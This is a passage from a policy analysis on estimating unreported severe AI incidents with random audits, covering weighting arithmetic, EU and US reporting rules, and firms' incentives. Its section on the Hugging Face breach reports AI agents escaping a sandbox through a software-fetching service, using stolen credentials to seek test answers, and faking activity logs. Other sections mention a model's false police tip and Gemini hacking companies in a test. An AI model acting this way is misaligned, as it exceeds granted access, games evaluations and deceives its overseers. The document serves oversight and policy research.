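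The count is 37% too high because more incidents lie just below the threshold than just above it. The tail index does not change.

Regrading takes less work than auditing, since 2,000 audits produce only about 42 harmful cases. A second panel could grade all of them without knowing their weights or the first panel's decisions. It should review the cases graded mild as well as those graded severe, because reviewing only the severe ones would remove false severe cases without restoring any that the first panel had wrongly graded mild.

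The regulator also needs to use the same definition of severity for reports and audits. Coppock and colleagues call this requirement outcome stability, meaning that a case must have the same outcome whichever phase of the study records it. If firms leave legal costs out of their reports but auditors include them, unreported incidents will look more severe than identical reported ones.

Some disputes will remain after regrading. The tax study uses the auditors' recommendations before any appeal, and Guyton and colleagues acknowledge that the line between legal avoidance and evasion is sometimes unclear. An AI regulator could publish one estimate based on its auditors' findings and another that excludes every disputed case. If the only severe case in the sample is disputed, the estimate is 59 with it and 10 without it.

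### How far the conclusion moves

A sensitivity analysis shows how an estimate changes as the assumptions behind it change. Coppock and colleagues use a single number, δ, for the share of unresolved cases that take the most extreme value, and assume that the rest resemble the resolved cases. When δ is 0, the unresolved cases make no difference, and when it is 1, the analysis gives the worst-case bounds. In their experiment, the apparent effect of the article stopped being statistically significant at the 10% level once δ reached 0.07, so the finding depended on almost all the unresolved cases resembling the resolved ones.

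For severe AI incidents, the analyst can vary detection as well. Suppose again that auditors resolve 1,500 cases, find one severe incident among them and leave 500 unresolved. If a share *q* of the unresolved cases involved severe harm, the estimate is

*10 + 49 × (1 / s + 500 × q)*

| Severe cases among the 500 unresolved (invented example) | *s* = 100% | *s* = 75% | *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
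| None | 59 | 75 | 108 |
| Same rate as in resolved cases | 75 | 97 | 141 |
| One | 108 | 124 | 157 |
| Five | 304 | 320 | 353 |

The table assumes that the one severe case is graded correctly, and it leaves out sampling error, which is large in every cell.

The analyst can also calculate how many unresolved cases would have to be severe to overturn a conclusion, such as a regulator's planned announcement that there were fewer than 200 severe incidents. With perfect detection, the estimate passes 200 if three of the 500 unresolved cases were severe. If auditors detect only half of severe incidents, two such cases are enough. A regulator that has not investigated a random sample of its refusals would have little basis for ruling that out.

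By contrast, deployers left at least one severe incident unreported if the auditors were right about the one they found, whatever the values of *s* and *q*.

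## Who could order random audits, and how firms would respond

Auditors need the legal right to examine a firm that has reported nothing. As of December 2026, none of the incident reporting rules in the EU, California, New York or Washington sets up random audits of such firms, although EU authorities have some of the necessary powers. Firms would change what they report and record once they knew audits were coming, which would affect how to interpret an estimate.

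### What the reporting rules allow

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand information from a company, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It could use these powers on a company that had reported nothing, but neither article provides for selecting firms or sessions at random.

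Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives August 2026 as the starting date. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Few firms are likely to file reports under Article 73 before those dates.

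National authorities in the EU come closest to having the power to sample. The EU's general regulation on product surveillance, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, lets these authorities check samples of products and inspect premises without notice. It also requires them to set priorities by risk. A random draw could meet that requirement if riskier systems had a higher, known chance of selection.

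California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports that developers submit. Its reporting section, in Counsel Stack's copy, gives the office no power to inspect a developer that has submitted none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

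New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and gives developers 72 hours to report. Matias and Zhang list regular audits among its requirements, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits third-party audits. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to make rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). No one has tested whether that authority extends to random audits.

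The US federal government moved quickly in October 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The practices also cover near misses, but they are voluntary. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out.

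| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Power over firms that reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reporting duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Demands for information and evaluations of models |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Inspections and sample checks by national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None in the reporting section |
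| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Broad rulemaking authority, but no third-party audits |
| US federal practices | Published in October 2026, voluntary | None |

Six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. But auditors can test a company's safeguards without sampling any sessions, so such an audit won't necessarily produce an estimate of how many incidents occurred.

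### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a serious incident can fall outside a reporting law. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they reasoned that it might have the test answers.

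Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. According to the news site Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but only for an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

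At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in SB 53 require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that this was deliberate, because amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

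The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls. It applies only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and apparently had not planned an attack on a real company. But they doubt that the breach met the category's other conditions, because the models may have used every available means without trying to hide it, and an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from a catastrophe.

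OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. This is broader than California's definition, but Fischer and Presta note that it arguably excludes the breach too. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that other lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act.

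The AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered about their incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the AI Office knew about it anyway.

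### How a threshold removes cases

A legal reporting threshold keeps smaller incidents out of the reports even if every firm obeys the law. Suppose the deployers in the invented example only had to report losses above $1 billion, and the tail has an α of 1.2. Then (1/1,000)^1.2 of severe incidents, or about one in 4,000, would be large enough to report. With 60 severe incidents a year, a regulator would receive one report about every 66 years.

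An analyst could in principle estimate the number of severe incidents from the number of reports, since each incident above $1 billion would imply about 4,000 above $1 million. But her estimate would be zero in almost every year and about 4,000 in the rare year with a report.

Random audits can fill this gap only if auditors are authorized to look for incidents that nobody had to report. If their mandate had covered only violations of the reporting law, they could have examined OpenAI's test, agreed with California's officials and recorded nothing. An audit law therefore needs its own definition of harm, which should stay the same when the reporting threshold changes.

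### What an audit law would need

An audit law would first need to give the regulator a list to sample from. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems would be a start, but most private deployers won't have to register in it. New York's law identifies the developers of the largest models, but not most of the firms that use them. Neither list would include the internal test in which the Hugging Face breach began, so the audit law would also need to cover logs from training and testing.

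Firms would then have to keep their logs until the audit. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems once those duties apply. Suppose auditors in the invented example draw their sample at the end of each year, and firms delete logs after six months. If incidents are spread evenly over the year and auditors can't detect severe incidents without logs, the estimate will average 35 severe incidents instead of 60. Auditors could draw a sample every month instead, or the law could require firms to keep logs for 18 months.

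Longer retention also keeps records available when an incident is detected late. Hoefer reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company discovered this in late September and notified the police in early October.

Besides activity logs, Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep documentation of the system and its tools, and to give investigators both on request. The federal practices recommend tamper-resistant logs, which matter more now that agents have faked their own logs. A firm could also send the regulator a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The code would not reveal what the logs contain, but it would show whether the firm had edited them after learning of an audit.

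Access is harder to arrange because logs can contain customers' private conversations and firms' trade secrets. Auditors could read the logs on the firm's premises and take away only a severity grade and the evidence for it. The analyst doesn't need names because the estimate depends only on severities and weights. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and an audit law could exempt audit files too.

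The law would also have to require selected firms to cooperate, because refusals can undo the benefit of a random draw. The penalty for refusing has to exceed what a firm could save by hiding an incident. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In the invented example, the average severe loss is $6 million, so a firm that would have to compensate its victims might prefer to pay the fine.

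### How current proposals compare

Most current proposals focus more on explaining known incidents than on counting unknown ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations, including reports on near misses and on incidents during training and internal use, rules on which data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers after a serious event. Because these investigations start from known cases, they could not show how many incidents went unnoticed.

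Several of the proposals would still make random audits easier. Rules on preserving data would give auditors the logs. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent caused an incident, which would help auditors match victims' records to a developer. Near misses are probably much more common than severe harm, so audits could measure reasonably precisely how often firms report them. Auditors could also give firms with many near misses a higher chance of selection. But a firm that readily reports near misses might still hide severe harm, so auditors can't assume that it reports both at the same rate.

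GovAI also recommends testing safe harbours, which address the fear of liability described earlier by protecting a firm from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Hoefer notes that reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a deposit that developers would get back in stages if they participate in good faith. The EU offers weaker protection. Its reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a victim can still sue.

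A safe harbour also harms victims if it takes away their right to compensation. A narrower version could waive only the regulator's fines, and only for incidents that a firm reported before the audit draw.

### When a firm would choose to report

A simple model shows how audits and safe harbours work together. Let *C* be what a report would cost a firm in lawsuits and lost business, and let *F* be the fine for hiding an incident. As before, η is the chance of an audit and *s* is the chance that the audit detects the incident. If an audit is the only way the incident can come to light, a firm that stays silent expects to pay *η × s × (C + F)*. It saves money by reporting if

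*C < η × s × (C + F)*

With η at 1/49 and perfect detection, the fine has to be more than 48 times the cost of reporting. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be high enough only for firms whose reporting costs were below about $21,000. If auditors detected only half of incidents, the fine would have to be more than 97 times the cost.

A fixed fine could also make reporting depend more on severity. Suppose reporting an incident costs a firm a fifth of the loss the incident caused, and the fine is $48 million. Firms would then report incidents of up to $5 million and hide larger ones. In the invented example, they would report about 51 of the 60 severe incidents, but the nine or so they hid would account for 72% of expected severe harm. A safe harbour that halved the cost of reporting would raise the cut-off to $10 million. Firms would still hide about four severe incidents, which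 would account for 63% of the expected severe harm. A fine that rose in proportion to the loss would avoid this problem.

Leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits by victims also make it riskier for real firms not to report incidents. But managers may underestimate a small chance of an audit or expect to leave before one happens.

### The Danish tax experiment

Some of the best experimental evidence on how audits change reporting comes from Denmark. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the tax authority on a stratified random sample of about 42,800 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that half the people in their group would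 be. A comparison group received no letter.

The first round of audits showed that people had left out only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others also reported to the authority, but around 40% of the income that no one else reported. Both an earlier audit and a letter led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letters had a larger effect when they said an audit was certain. Neither affected income that third parties had reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

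An AI incident often resembles self-reported income, because the firm may be the only party that knows about it. This suggests that audits would raise reporting most where no victim, insurer or hosting company has its own record, and that a regulator could gain as much from third-party records as from the threat of audits.

The size of the Danish effect is a poor guide to how AI firms would respond. Taxpayers received letters giving an audit chance of 50% or 100%, compared with about 2% in the invented example. Employees declare income every year and mostly have small amounts to hide, whereas severe AI incidents are rare and one report could threaten a firm's survival. Firms also have lawyers and engineers who can change what gets recorded. Higher declared income also does not prove that people declared everything, since the American tax audits missed most offshore accounts.

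An AI regulator could run a similar experiment rather than assume that the result carries over. It could send letters to a random half of the 100,000 deployers, announcing a higher chance of an audit, then compare the number of reports from each half. If the letters had no effect, it would expect about 1,000 reports from each. If they raised reporting by 20%, the difference would be 200, with a standard error of about 47, which is easy to detect. But each half would normally report only five severe incidents. Even if the letters doubled that to ten, the difference of five would have a standard error of about four. The experiment could therefore show that letters increase reporting in general and still miss a large effect on reports of severe incidents.

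### Thinner logs and activity off the list

Firms could also respond to audits by recording less. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive in risk assessments. If a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by doing them badly or not at all. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one.

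When firms keep fewer logs, estimates of severe harm can fall without any improvement in safety. Suppose that auditors in the invented example detect every severe incident in the first year but only 60% in the second, because firms have stopped recording what their agents do. The average estimate would fall from 60 to 40 even if just as many severe incidents occurred. A regulator should therefore publish the share of audits with missing or incomplete logs alongside each estimate, and treat those audits as unresolved.

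Firms could also move risky activity off the list. A deployer could switch to an open-weight model on its own machines, or a developer could leave dangerous tests to a contractor. Activity could also be left off the list unintentionally. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. A list of Google's own tests might have omitted that run. Auditors could ask firms to list their contractors' tests and check the list against payment records or bills for computing power.

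### Keeping the draw random and secret

The regulator should close the reporting period before it draws the sample, and tell nobody in advance which firms it will select. Suppose it instead gives the 2,000 selected deployers in the invented example a month's notice, and those with a severe incident quickly report it. On average, about one will do so. That incident then counts once, as a reported case, instead of 49 times, as an audited one. The estimate will average about 11 instead of 60, even though every firm has told the truth by the time the auditors arrive.

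Telling firms at the start of the year that they had been selected for audit would cause a different bias, because they might take more care than the rest. Their incidents would then no longer represent those of unselected firms.

The regulator has to record every deployment's inclusion probability. It can keep the draw secret and still announce the general chance of an audit, which gives firms a reason to report. But it should be careful about revealing what makes its screen flag a deployment. Suppose auditors use the screen described earlier, with 630 audits of flagged deployments and 1,370 of unflagged ones, and firms learn how to avoid being flagged. If all 50 unreported severe incidents end up in the unflagged group, the estimate is still right on average, but its standard error rises from 31 to 58, which is higher than it would be with no screen.

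Firms also need protection from a regulator that calls a targeted investigation random. Before the draw, the regulator could deposit the list, the selection probabilities and a sealed random number with a court or another independent body. After notifying the selected firms, it could unseal the number so that anyone with access to the list could repeat the draw.

### What the estimate describes

If audits change behaviour, the estimate describes harm and reporting in a year with audits. If the audits in the invented example led deployers to report 30 of the 60 severe incidents instead of 10, the weighted estimate would still average 60, because its average does not depend on how many incidents deployers report. Its standard error would fall from 49 to 38.

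But the regulator can't use the new reporting rate to correct older data. In the year with audits, deployers reported half of severe incidents, so an analyst might double the previous year's ten reports and estimate 20 severe incidents, when there were 60. She would make the same mistake if she applied the rate to a country or sector without audits.
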